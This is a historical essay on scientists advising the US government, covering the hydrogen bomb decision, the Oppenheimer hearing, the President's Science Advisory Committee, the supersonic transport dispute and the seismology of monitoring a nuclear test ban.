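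In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The wording was more cautious than an order for a crash programme, which is how people often describe it. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman directed the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible, at a scale and pace to be agreed with the Defense Department (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman, 1950). The commitment grew in July, shortly after the Korean War began, when Truman asked Congress for $260 million for new AEC plants to carry out the January directive, as he explained in his *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950).

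Teller and Lawrence probably made less difference to Truman's decision than their side's victory suggests. The Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs and McMahon would have pushed him the same way without them, and he would have found it very hard to explain to Congress why he had renounced a weapon the Soviet Union might build. But the two physicists made it impossible to present the committee's advice as the united opinion of the experts.

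### How the Teller–Ulam design changed the argument

Teller's original design was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium next to a fission bomb. The bomb was supposed to heat the nearest deuterium until it fused, starting a reaction that would spread along the cylinder. Later in 1950, after Truman's decision, Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that the design did not work because the reaction would not spread efficiently. The physicists Garwin and Gottfried (2005) recount this in *Hans in War and Peace*, a memoir of Hans Bethe.

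In the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam came up with a design that removed the main technical objection to the hydrogen bomb. Radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel before the explosion can blow it apart. Compressed fuel reacts much faster, so it can burn before it cools or scatters.

Many opponents then changed course. Bethe publicly condemned the weapon on moral grounds in 1950 but soon joined the work, hoping to prove the bomb impossible. After the 1951 discovery, he assumed that Soviet physicists would find the same method, and he spent more than a year at Los Alamos helping to build the weapon. Oppenheimer later testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds, and that only the military, political and human questions remained (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

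Those questions mattered more once the bomb was likely to exist, but the scientists were now in a weaker position to raise them. In 1949 an official could have agreed with the committee because the weapon was wrong or because it was a doubtful investment, without saying which. The new design left only the moral case, on which physicists had no special authority. It also made their earlier doubts look like a pretext. That was mostly unfair, since the majority had said the bomb should never be built, and Bethe still called it a calamity in 1954. But the six had put their technical doubts and their moral objection in the same statement, which made it hard to tell how strongly they would oppose the bomb if the design improved.

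*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article published after the government declassified the report, concludes that the committee's advice was basically correct. The committee's hopes for an agreement were probably mistaken. According to Garwin and Gottfried, Sakharov's memoirs show that the Soviet leaders would never have considered renouncing the weapon. But the majority argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so their advice did not rely on Soviet restraint. Truman's decision meant that nobody found out whether they were right about deterrence.

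### The Panel of Consultants on Disarmament

Oppenheimer tried again in 1952, this time through the State Department. In April Acheson appointed him to a five-member Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which he chaired. The other members were Vannevar Bush, two former State Department officials and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the first full test of a hydrogen device, which the AEC planned to hold at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific on 1 November.

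The panel saw the test as a point of no return because a success would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and give them an urgent reason to match it. If both countries agreed not to test, each could monitor the other from a distance by looking for radioactive debris, without the inspections that Moscow always refused. The panel also argued that the United States and its allies had more cities and bases worth hitting with hydrogen bombs than the Soviet bloc had, so the United States might be worse off in a world where both sides had them. Bush also told Acheson that an outgoing president should not commit his successor to such a world a few days before an election.

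Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it by testing. He also thought that an American lead might frighten them into an agreement. The panel had almost no allies in Washington, since many of those who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had left office or changed their minds. At a meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new Defense Secretary, quickly dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule and destroyed the island where it took place.

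The panel had more success with its final report of January 1953, which warned of a "strange stability" in which each side could destroy the other and would have to keep choosing not to. The report urged the government to be more open with the public about the arms race. President Eisenhower liked the idea and started a public information campaign, Operation Candor. He did not adopt the broader approach to disarmament that the panel had meant this openness to support, and his defence policy relied more heavily on nuclear weapons.

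### The security hearing

By then Oppenheimer had powerful enemies. In 1949 he had publicly humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing by dismissing his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes. He had also angered the Air Force by recommending small battlefield weapons and air defences when it wanted large bombs and the aircraft to carry them. Eisenhower appointed Strauss chairman of the AEC in June 1953. Strauss told Eisenhower he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme.

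In November William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's executive director, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer* (1953) opens with a long list of agencies whose secrets Oppenheimer saw, from the National Security Council to the CIA. Borden concluded that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret material. Strauss hoped Oppenheimer would resign quietly, but he refused because resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

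Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, set out the charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953). Most were about Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and relatives before and during the war. Army security officers had known about these ties when he ran Los Alamos. The most damaging charge involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had approached him on behalf of someone seeking information for the Soviets. Oppenheimer had waited months to report the approach and at first refused to name Chevalier.

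The last charge used Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb as evidence against him. Nichols accused him of opposing the bomb as immoral and infeasible, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuading other scientists not to work on it. He said this opposition had "definitely slowed down its development". In the same paragraph he quoted the committee's "better than even" estimate, which made Oppenheimer's technical doubts look dishonest. On 7 April 1954, five days before the hearing opened, Eisenhower told reporters that the programme had not been delayed.

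A three-man Personnel Security Board heard forty witnesses in secret over four weeks. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes how Strauss chose the board's members largely because he expected them to rule against Oppenheimer, and had the FBI bug the defence lawyers' offices. In six months the FBI delivered at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Roger Robb, the AEC's trial lawyer. Robb received a clearance in eight days, but Oppenheimer's lawyers never got one, so they could not see the classified documents Robb used against their client.

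Teller testified for the AEC on 28 April. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but had found many of his actions confusing. He said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Asked about Oppenheimer's judgement since 1945, he said it would be wiser not to grant clearance. Teller, who had a strong reason to explain himself, later claimed that he had meant to recommend clearing Oppenheimer until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's secret testimony just before Teller took the stand.

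The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet, and it rejected the charge that he had refused to cooperate after Truman's decision. But it also found that the hydrogen bomb project would have gone faster if he had supported it "enthusiastically", and that this had affected the country's security. Two of the three members declined to recommend restoring his clearance because they could not find that it would be "clearly consistent with the security interests of the United States" (quoted in Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The third, the chemist Ward Evans, dissented.

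On 29 June 1954 the AEC's commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. The majority based its opinion on his character and associations and stated that he had been entitled to his views on the hydrogen bomb. Commissioner Thomas Murray voted with the majority for separate reasons, writing in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Murray, 1954) that neither the board nor his colleagues had interpreted the evidence correctly. The dissenter was Henry Smyth, a physicist who, like Oppenheimer, had opposed the Super in 1949.

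Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the AEC's 1954 decision on 16 December 2022, more than fifty years after Oppenheimer's death. *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says that the process violated the AEC's own regulations. Her order dealt with the fairness of the proceeding and did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

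### The costs to Oppenheimer, Teller and later advisers

Oppenheimer lost all his official influence. Most physicists still respected him, and the AEC gave him its Fermi Award in 1963, but it never restored his clearance.

Teller's reputation suffered mainly among physicists, many of whom never forgave him. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on "Loyalty" (1948)*, thinks Teller is blamed somewhat too much. Teller's testimony took up 18 of the transcript's 992 pages, and Wellerstein finds no evidence that it changed anyone's mind. He thinks Oppenheimer did himself much more harm in some 230 pages of testimony, in which he was inconsistent and admitted lying to security officers. But Teller had turned on a former friend largely over a difference of opinion. His colleagues also disliked his enthusiasm for very large weapons, so it is hard to say how much the testimony alone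 hurt his reputation. Officials continued to trust him, and he already had a place to work at a second weapons laboratory, Livermore.

Teller had once feared the same kind of inquiry. In 1948, when Los Alamos invited him back, he wrote to its director that he did not want to have to avoid people just because they were communists. He described two such friends without naming them. The director replied that this would not be an obstacle, but that the FBI would welcome the names.

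Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer, predicted wider damage. "How can a scientist risk advising the Government", he asked, if a board may later judge how enthusiastic he was about a policy? The AEC gave scientists another reason to worry when it published the transcript in June 1954. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in its newsletter that the board had assured witnesses the AEC would not initiate any release.

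Yet within four years of the hearing, scientists had more access to the White House than before it. Eisenhower, who had cut off Oppenheimer's access to classified information, set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in 1957 and made Bethe one of its first members. Bethe had publicly attacked the hydrogen bomb and never said he was wrong to. On the committee, he pressed for a study of whether a nuclear test ban was technically feasible, then chaired the group that carried it out. His role suggests that the hearing had not taught officials to exclude dissenters, or dissenters to keep quiet.

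The hearing may still have made some advisers more careful. Scientists who declined to serve or softened their advice would have left little record of it, and Bethe was too eminent to be typical. Even his treatment of the test ban as a technical question may be a sign of caution, since the 1949 committee had told the government outright that a weapon was wrong. But a test ban did depend on whether instruments could detect explosions, and the failure of the 1949 advice was reason enough to try a different approach.

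## The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 to 1973

PSAC grew out of a committee with much less access to the president. In 1951 Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned the economy for war. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within weeks Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as his science adviser and moved the committee into the White House under Killian.

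Scientists had given Eisenhower two opposite views of Sputnik. Teller compared it to Pearl Harbor and called for massively accelerating work on hydrogen weapons. Rabi told the President that the United States was still ahead in overall strength and should respond with more money for basic research and science education. The historian Zuoyue Wang (2007) writes in *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* that Eisenhower disliked Teller's militaristic rhetoric and consciously chose Rabi's group. Wang credits the committee with "technological skepticism", a readiness to tell a president what technology could not do.

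PSAC therefore later agreed with Eisenhower partly because of how he had picked it. Rabi's remedy also suited the universities where most of the members worked. One of the projects PSAC supported was a two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford, which Eisenhower endorsed in 1959 at a cost of about $100 million. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* is about this accelerator.

PSAC had fewer than twenty members at a time. They kept their jobs elsewhere and usually came to Washington for two days a month. Panels of outside specialists did most of the detailed studies, about half of them on national security, with help from a small full-time staff. The committee's chairman was also the President's science adviser, who worked in Washington full time and could take a panel's findings directly to the President. The committee depended on him for its access to the President.

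In 1962 Kennedy gave his science adviser a second job as director of a new Office of Science and Technology (OST), which evaluated the research programmes of other agencies. Congress welcomed the change because the director of OST would have to testify before its committees. The adviser had always declined to answer their questions, citing his confidential relationship with the President.

### Access and results

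In *Fly Me to the Moon*, a master's thesis on PSAC, Rouwmaat (2020) argues that the science adviser's influence on space policy depended on how politically relevant the advice was, how tactful the adviser was, and how receptive the president was. The six advisers also differed a good deal in their access to the president, allies and rivals in the Pentagon.

| Adviser | Access | Allies | Rivals in the Pentagon | Best-known result |
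|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Killian, 1957–59 | Frequent, including National Security Council meetings | The Budget Bureau | The armed services, which wanted to run space projects | A civilian space agency |
| George Kistiakowsky, 1959–61 | Frequent | Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director | The Air Force, over nuclear targeting | A critical review of the nuclear war plan, which stayed in force |
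| Jerome Wiesner, 1961–64 | Close; he had advised Kennedy before the election | Kennedy's national security staff | The service chiefs | Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe |
| Donald Hornig, 1964–69 | Limited | The Budget Bureau | The Pentagon's own scientists and analysts | Advice against missile defence, which Johnson overrode |
| Lee DuBridge, 1969–70 | Limited, often through White House aides | Few | Supporters of missile defence | Advice against a supersonic airliner, which he later disowned |
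| Edward David, 1970–73 | Limited | Nixon's domestic policy staff | Little open conflict | A campaign for the airliner, which Congress cancelled |

Killian's clearest success was the creation of NASA as a civilian agency. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders in Congress that he was inclined to leave the space program to the Defense Department, since a second agency would duplicate its work. Killian and Vice President Nixon had reservations. On 5 March Eisenhower approved a proposal from Killian, the budget director and Nelson Rockefeller, who advised him on government organisation, for a civilian agency built around an existing aeronautics research body. Killian's influence is unusually easy to see here because Eisenhower's earlier view is on record. Nixon and many members of Congress also wanted a civilian agency, so Eisenhower might have changed his mind without Killian,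 but probably later and with a different plan.

Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, had the same access but less effect. In November 1960 Eisenhower sent him to Omaha to examine the first unified plan for nuclear war. He reported that it assigned far more weapons to many targets than were needed to destroy them. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings had frightened him, but he had two months left in office and did not change the plan.

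The best case from Kennedy's presidency is his decision to put coded locks on nuclear weapons. American forces had spread thousands of warheads around Europe, some on allied aircraft and missiles, with little except guards to prevent unauthorised use. On 29 May 1962 Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, sent Kennedy a memorandum in favour of the locks, which would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. He argued that they would protect against a deranged individual and deter troops from using weapons without orders in a crisis. Eight days later Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had pressed for better control since it toured European bases in 1960, and the weapons laboratories had already developed suitable devices. Kennedy would probably have ordered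 some locks anyway, so Wiesner more likely influenced how quickly he acted and how many weapons the order covered.

The decision to land on the Moon shows how little influence PSAC's access to the president gave it when his goal was not scientific. PSAC had consistently advised against sending people to the Moon, arguing correctly that satellites and robots would yield more science for less money. Wiesner wrote in December 1960 that he knew no scientist who would support even the existing level of space exploration for its scientific goals alone. Rouwmaat finds that Kennedy considered the advice carefully but wanted world prestige, and in May 1961 Kennedy committed the country to a landing.

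### Decline under Johnson and Nixon

Kennedy had chosen Hornig, a Princeton chemist, and Johnson inherited him but was never close to him. Hornig also faced a stronger Pentagon than Killian had. In 1958, with Killian's support, Eisenhower had reorganised the Defense Department and given it a powerful director of research and engineering. Robert McNamara, who became Defense Secretary in 1961, added a staff of civilian analysts. By the mid-1960s the Pentagon could answer a technical objection from PSAC with a longer study. PSAC's members still had no programme to defend, but a president had to be willing to overrule his own Defense Secretary to take their advice over the Pentagon's.

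The Vietnam War made President Johnson less likely to want PSAC's advice. Many academic scientists opposed the war, and some who had advised the government for years said so openly. Kistiakowsky cut his ties with the Defense Department over the war in 1968. Johnson came to associate university advisers with his opponents, though PSAC as a body did not campaign against him.

Nixon's distrust also affected the choice of a director for the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 1969 DuBridge, who had been president of the California Institute of Technology before joining the White House, recommended the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, a former PSAC member. The White House dropped Long because he opposed missile defence. After an outcry from scientists, Nixon admitted this was a mistake, but Long declined to be considered again. Wiesner, by then president of MIT, later appeared on a White House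 list of political opponents.

### The supersonic transport

In June 1963 Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were building one, the Concorde, and he wanted to keep the American lead in aviation. He said the programme could be redirected or ended if its technical problems went unsolved, its economics were poor, or its sonic boom disturbed the public too much. The boom is a shock wave that follows a supersonic aircraft along its whole route and covers a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal limited its pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruise and 2 pounds during acceleration.

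*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, describes how the programme missed these limits. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of those polled could not say they would learn to live with the booms. Boeing then won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the swing mechanism proved too heavy. Rather than cancel the project, the FAA accepted an aircraft weighing 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, with an expected boom of 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

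When Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the programme. A committee of senior officials carried out one, and its panels reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic boom intolerable and that the economics were in serious doubt. Nixon asked DuBridge for a separate, independent assessment, which DuBridge assigned to an outside panel led by PSAC's Richard Garwin, who worked at IBM. Garwin's panel recommended ending the development contracts and government funding for the prototype. On 23 September 1969, Nixon announced that the programme would go ahead. His administration promised that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, and it kept Garwin's report secret.

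DuBridge then had to defend a decision he had advised against. In March 1969 he had written that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later Senator William Proxmire asked the members of the officials' committee whether anything they had learned since had changed their minds. All replied that their views were substantially the same except DuBridge, who wrote that the President had a broader view and that he now shared the President's faith in American industry. "I am a soldier", he told a congressman. On 3 April 1970 he wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel think he evidently meant to deceive Reuss, and it is hard to read the letter any other way, since the report had called for an end to the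 programme.

His reversal looks like co-optation, because he cited no new fact and the change suited his employer. As a full-time official, though, he perhaps owed the President public support that Garwin did not. That duty might excuse silence or a bland statement of policy, but not a misleading account of someone else's report. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) treated such conduct as part of a wider practice in which the executive branch used its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of their advice.

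Garwin testified against the SST in 1970, after DuBridge had mentioned his report in public and several congressional committees had invited him. He explained how the FAA had issued weaker specifications each time Boeing missed the old ones. His most quoted point was that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's perceived noise was 125 decibels, compared with 108 for a jumbo jet that met the new standard. Every 10 decibels multiplies the sound power by ten, so a gap of 17 multiplies it by about fifty. Government witnesses tried to dispute the comparison, but their own technical experts agreed with it.

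Garwin did not discuss the report itself. In a magazine interview that year, reprinted in *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025), he compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve one without using information from another. Since few people understood these programmes, he thought he had a duty to share his experience with Congress as well. The comparison has a weakness, because a lawyer would not normally take a second client whose case opposed the first one's. But Garwin was a part-time adviser, and the facts he gave Congress about noise and cost did not depend on what he had told Nixon.

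Garwin joined a campaign that had been running for three years. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff worked in his spare time, used only public information, and sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear regular booms. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the SST issue at the Department of Transportation, organised a coalition of opponents and helped persuade fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the project. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, testified that the aircraft's exhaust might damage the upper atmosphere.

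The House approved the money that month by only 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41. In March 1971 both houses ended the programme, on which the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. David, who had replaced DuBridge, had campaigned for the aircraft and, with thirty-four scientists and engineers, had issued a statement criticising the Senate vote.

Primack and von Hippel call the contributions of inside and outside scientists indispensable, and they think Shurcliff was perhaps the most effective of these scientists. But they think Congress withdrew its support mainly because money was tight and it had other priorities. One environmental campaigner said that a ninety-minute talk with Garwin did most to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire against the SST. Even if he was right, McIntyre's vote did not decide the outcome, because the Senate margin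 was eleven votes. Garwin's confidential report had not persuaded the one person it was written for, but his testimony was a useful part of a broad campaign.

He and the other critics also lost some trust because of the work. Senator Barry Goldwater accused the SST's opponents of using the "big lie" technique of Nazi propaganda, and listed the fight against the hydrogen bomb among earlier scares by some of the same people.

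### *Soucie v. David*

Reuss could not get the Garwin report. Gary Soucie, the executive director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and W. Lloyd Tupling then sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which gives anyone a right to federal agency records, with nine exemptions. The White House argued that the report belonged to the President, and the trial judge agreed that OST was part of the President's office and not an agency.

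The appeals court reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971, a few weeks after Congress had cancelled the SST. In *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971) reasoned that OST might have counted as the President's staff if it had only advised him. But OST also had its own duty, inherited from the NSF, to evaluate federal programmes, and Congress had accepted its creation in 1962 partly to get better information. OST was therefore an agency, and the Garwin report was one of its records. The law protected advice given during policymaking, but generally not factual material that a court could separate from the advice. Bazelon sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which parts of the report were exempt.

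Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but doubted that the suit was necessary. He wrote that Congress could call any member of the panel and ask for his views on the aircraft, as it had done with Garwin. In his view, only what each member had told the President should stay secret, because advisers will be less frank if they expect publication. This is a reasonable defence of confidential advice, but it depends on members being willing to testify and officials not misdescribing the report in the meantime.

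The trial judge never had to decide the question, because David released the report on 17 August 1971 and the court dismissed the case on 30 August. In the letter releasing it, which the Environmental Law Reporter reprinted in *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), David wrote that other reviews had recommended continuing the programme. Airlines and aeronautical experts had sent in more favourable analyses, but the panels of Nixon's own officials had not.

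### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In January 1973, just after his second inauguration, Nixon abolished PSAC and moved to close OST. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* (Peace Magazine), Frank von Hippel writes that Nixon did so "probably in significant part" because Garwin had spoken publicly about the SST and missile defence. Bridger makes the broader claim that the administration dismantled the whole advisory system because some top scientists had become publicly disaffected.

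Garwin's testimony very likely mattered, since it gave an already suspicious White House a clear example of an adviser working against the President in Congress. But the timing makes revenge alone an unlikely explanation. Nearly two years passed between the end of the SST and the end of PSAC, and Nixon let Garwin serve until 1972. The reorganisation plan that closed OST also closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, as part of an effort to shrink the President's office. Von Hippel, who had written about the affair, was also Garwin's friend and admirer.

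Nixon could have replaced disloyal members with loyal ones, and the scientists who signed David's statement show that he would have found candidates. He closed the committee instead, which suggests he no longer saw much use for its advice. PSAC was easy to abolish after ten years of declining access, and Garwin's public dissent probably helped Nixon decide to do it. If Garwin had kept quiet, PSAC might have survived longer, but it would have had little influence on a president who did not want to hear from it.

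### The successors

Nixon gave the science adviser's duties to the director of the NSF, Guyford Stever, who kept his existing job and worked outside the White House. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, when it passed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and President Ford signed it that May. A president can ignore OSTP or leave its top post empty, but only Congress can repeal the law.

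President George H. W. Bush revived the committee of outside advisers in 1990 as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). He created it by executive order, which any successor can revoke. Von Hippel judges that PCAST has never had the influence that PSAC had in its early years.

President Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 and named its first thirteen members in March 2026, with the investor David Sacks and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as co-chairs. Most of the thirteen were senior technology executives or investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of AMD and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The main exception was John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics and had a long career in university research, though he too had co-founded a company.

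## Experts on both sides of the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

The campaign to stop nuclear testing began over fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Pauling predicted that continued atmospheric testing would cause more cancer deaths, while Teller answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more. Bethe and his colleagues on PSAC separately studied whether the United States could tell if the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban.

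Tests in the air or the sea are hard to hide because sound waves and debris travel a long way. A deep underground explosion releases no debris, and the only sign of it from a distance is a tremor, which an earthquake can also cause.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Physicists measure an explosion's energy, or yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. Seismologists measure a tremor's size by magnitude, a scale on which each whole unit means waves ten times as large.

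Monitoring a test ban requires detecting a tremor above the background noise and identifying whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. In 1958 the only accepted method of identification used first motion, the direction the ground moves when the fastest wave arrives. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, masses of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward reading therefore points to an earthquake. Upward readings at every station suggest an explosion but don't prove one, because the stations may be too far apart or too noisy to record an earthquake's downward motion. Identification therefore takes more stations and clearer signals than detection.

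When the debate started, seismologists had recorded only one fully contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. The AEC announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, the AEC raised the figure to about 2,300 miles because of a recording in Alaska. But *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the Alaskan instrument recorded many other tremors of similar size that day, so the larger figure was also a poor guide to what a monitoring system could do.

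Expert estimates varied accordingly. In early 1958, witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that ten to twenty-five stations on Soviet soil would be enough (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). Bethe's interagency panel reported in April that twenty-four stations and some mobile inspection teams could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons. It also judged that a ban would benefit the United States, although it included no diplomats. Teller objected that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating.

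### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on a way to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev complained that a ban was a political matter but gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article released by the CIA, it was in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

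The choice of American delegates was political, although John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said the scientists would treat the subject as purely technical and need no political guidance. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the chairman, James Fisk, was neutral, Robert Bacher moderately favoured a ban and Ernest Lawrence opposed one. Bethe went only as an adviser because opponents of a ban had objected to him. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three junior observers.

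The experts mostly agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. For underground tests, they had to decide how many control posts, or monitoring stations, the system needed. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air, and wanted to leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter of Rand and Harold Brown of Livermore, calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, with the first seismic motion visible at five stations. Fedorov said the Soviet Union would not accept that many.

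William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, plus ten ships. He believed this system would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small share of those equivalent to one kiloton. Both sides agreed to recommend it.

The 5-kiloton threshold was therefore partly a bargain. The experts could use seismology to estimate roughly how many posts a given threshold required, but not to decide which threshold a treaty needed. The system would also leave some earthquakes of about that size unidentified each year, 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reports that inspectors would have to search forty to eighty square miles for each. The Western experts wanted every suspicious event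 to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted the power to veto each inspection, and they left this disagreement to the diplomats.

On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower responded to the agreement by proposing that negotiations begin on 31 October and offering to suspend American tests for a year. The pause in testing lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests at the beginning of September 1961.

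### Hardtack II and the Berkner panel

In October 1958, just before the pause, the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. Richards and Zavales consider only Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at about 20, large enough to test the Geneva estimates.

Killian, the President's science adviser, brought the results to senior officials on 30 December. The waves were only about 60 per cent as large as Rainier had led the experts to expect, and first motion was weaker relative to the rest of the signal. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a group of seismologists concluded that the Geneva statements about 5 kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk explained that the results had changed detection very little and that the problem was identification.

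A modest error in wave size had a large effect because small earthquakes are far more common than big ones. If a 5-kiloton explosion produces a smaller tremor than expected, many more earthquakes resemble it. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, instead of 20 to 100, would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion.

Killian appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to find out whether better equipment could restore the original threshold without more manned posts. In its March 1959 report, the panel recommended raising the number of seismographs at each post from 10 to 100. Adding their recordings together partly cancels random noise, and the signal becomes clearer by roughly the square root of the number of instruments, so ten times as many make it about three times clearer. The panel also estimated that unmanned stations 170 kilometres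 apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. In seven months the estimated threshold had risen from 5 kilotons to 20 and then fallen to about one, though the last estimate depended on equipment that nobody had yet installed.

Soviet negotiators refused to consider the Hardtack results until November 1959, when scientists from both sides met again in what they called Technical Working Group 2. They could not agree on how a yield of *Y* kilotons translates into a magnitude *M*:

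- American formula: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet formula: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The logarithm of one is zero, so the Americans expected a one-kiloton explosion to have a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets expected 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000.

Part of the difference came from the choice of recordings. A layer deep in the Earth bends waves away from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, which makes their readings weak. The Soviet seismologists excluded these readings as unreliable, while the Americans included them in their average. Both choices were scientifically defensible, and each suited the government of the scientists who made it.

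Barth found that at these talks every scientist's position on the technical questions matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed sharply about whether to have a ban. This pattern could be a sign of co-optation, though Barth saw no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Loyalty to an institution explains Bethe's position less well, because he wanted a ban and the American reading of the data made one harder to get.

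### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, Richard's brother and also a physicist at Rand, presented a method of cheating, known as decoupling, that he and his colleagues had worked out at Teller's suggestion. A bomb that explodes while packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms its surroundings, which sends strong seismic waves through the ground. If it explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves.

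Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. If the signal is proportional to the yield, as in the American formula, a 20-kiloton explosion could look like one of about 0.07 kilotons. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten more likely, which would make the same explosion look like 2 kilotons.

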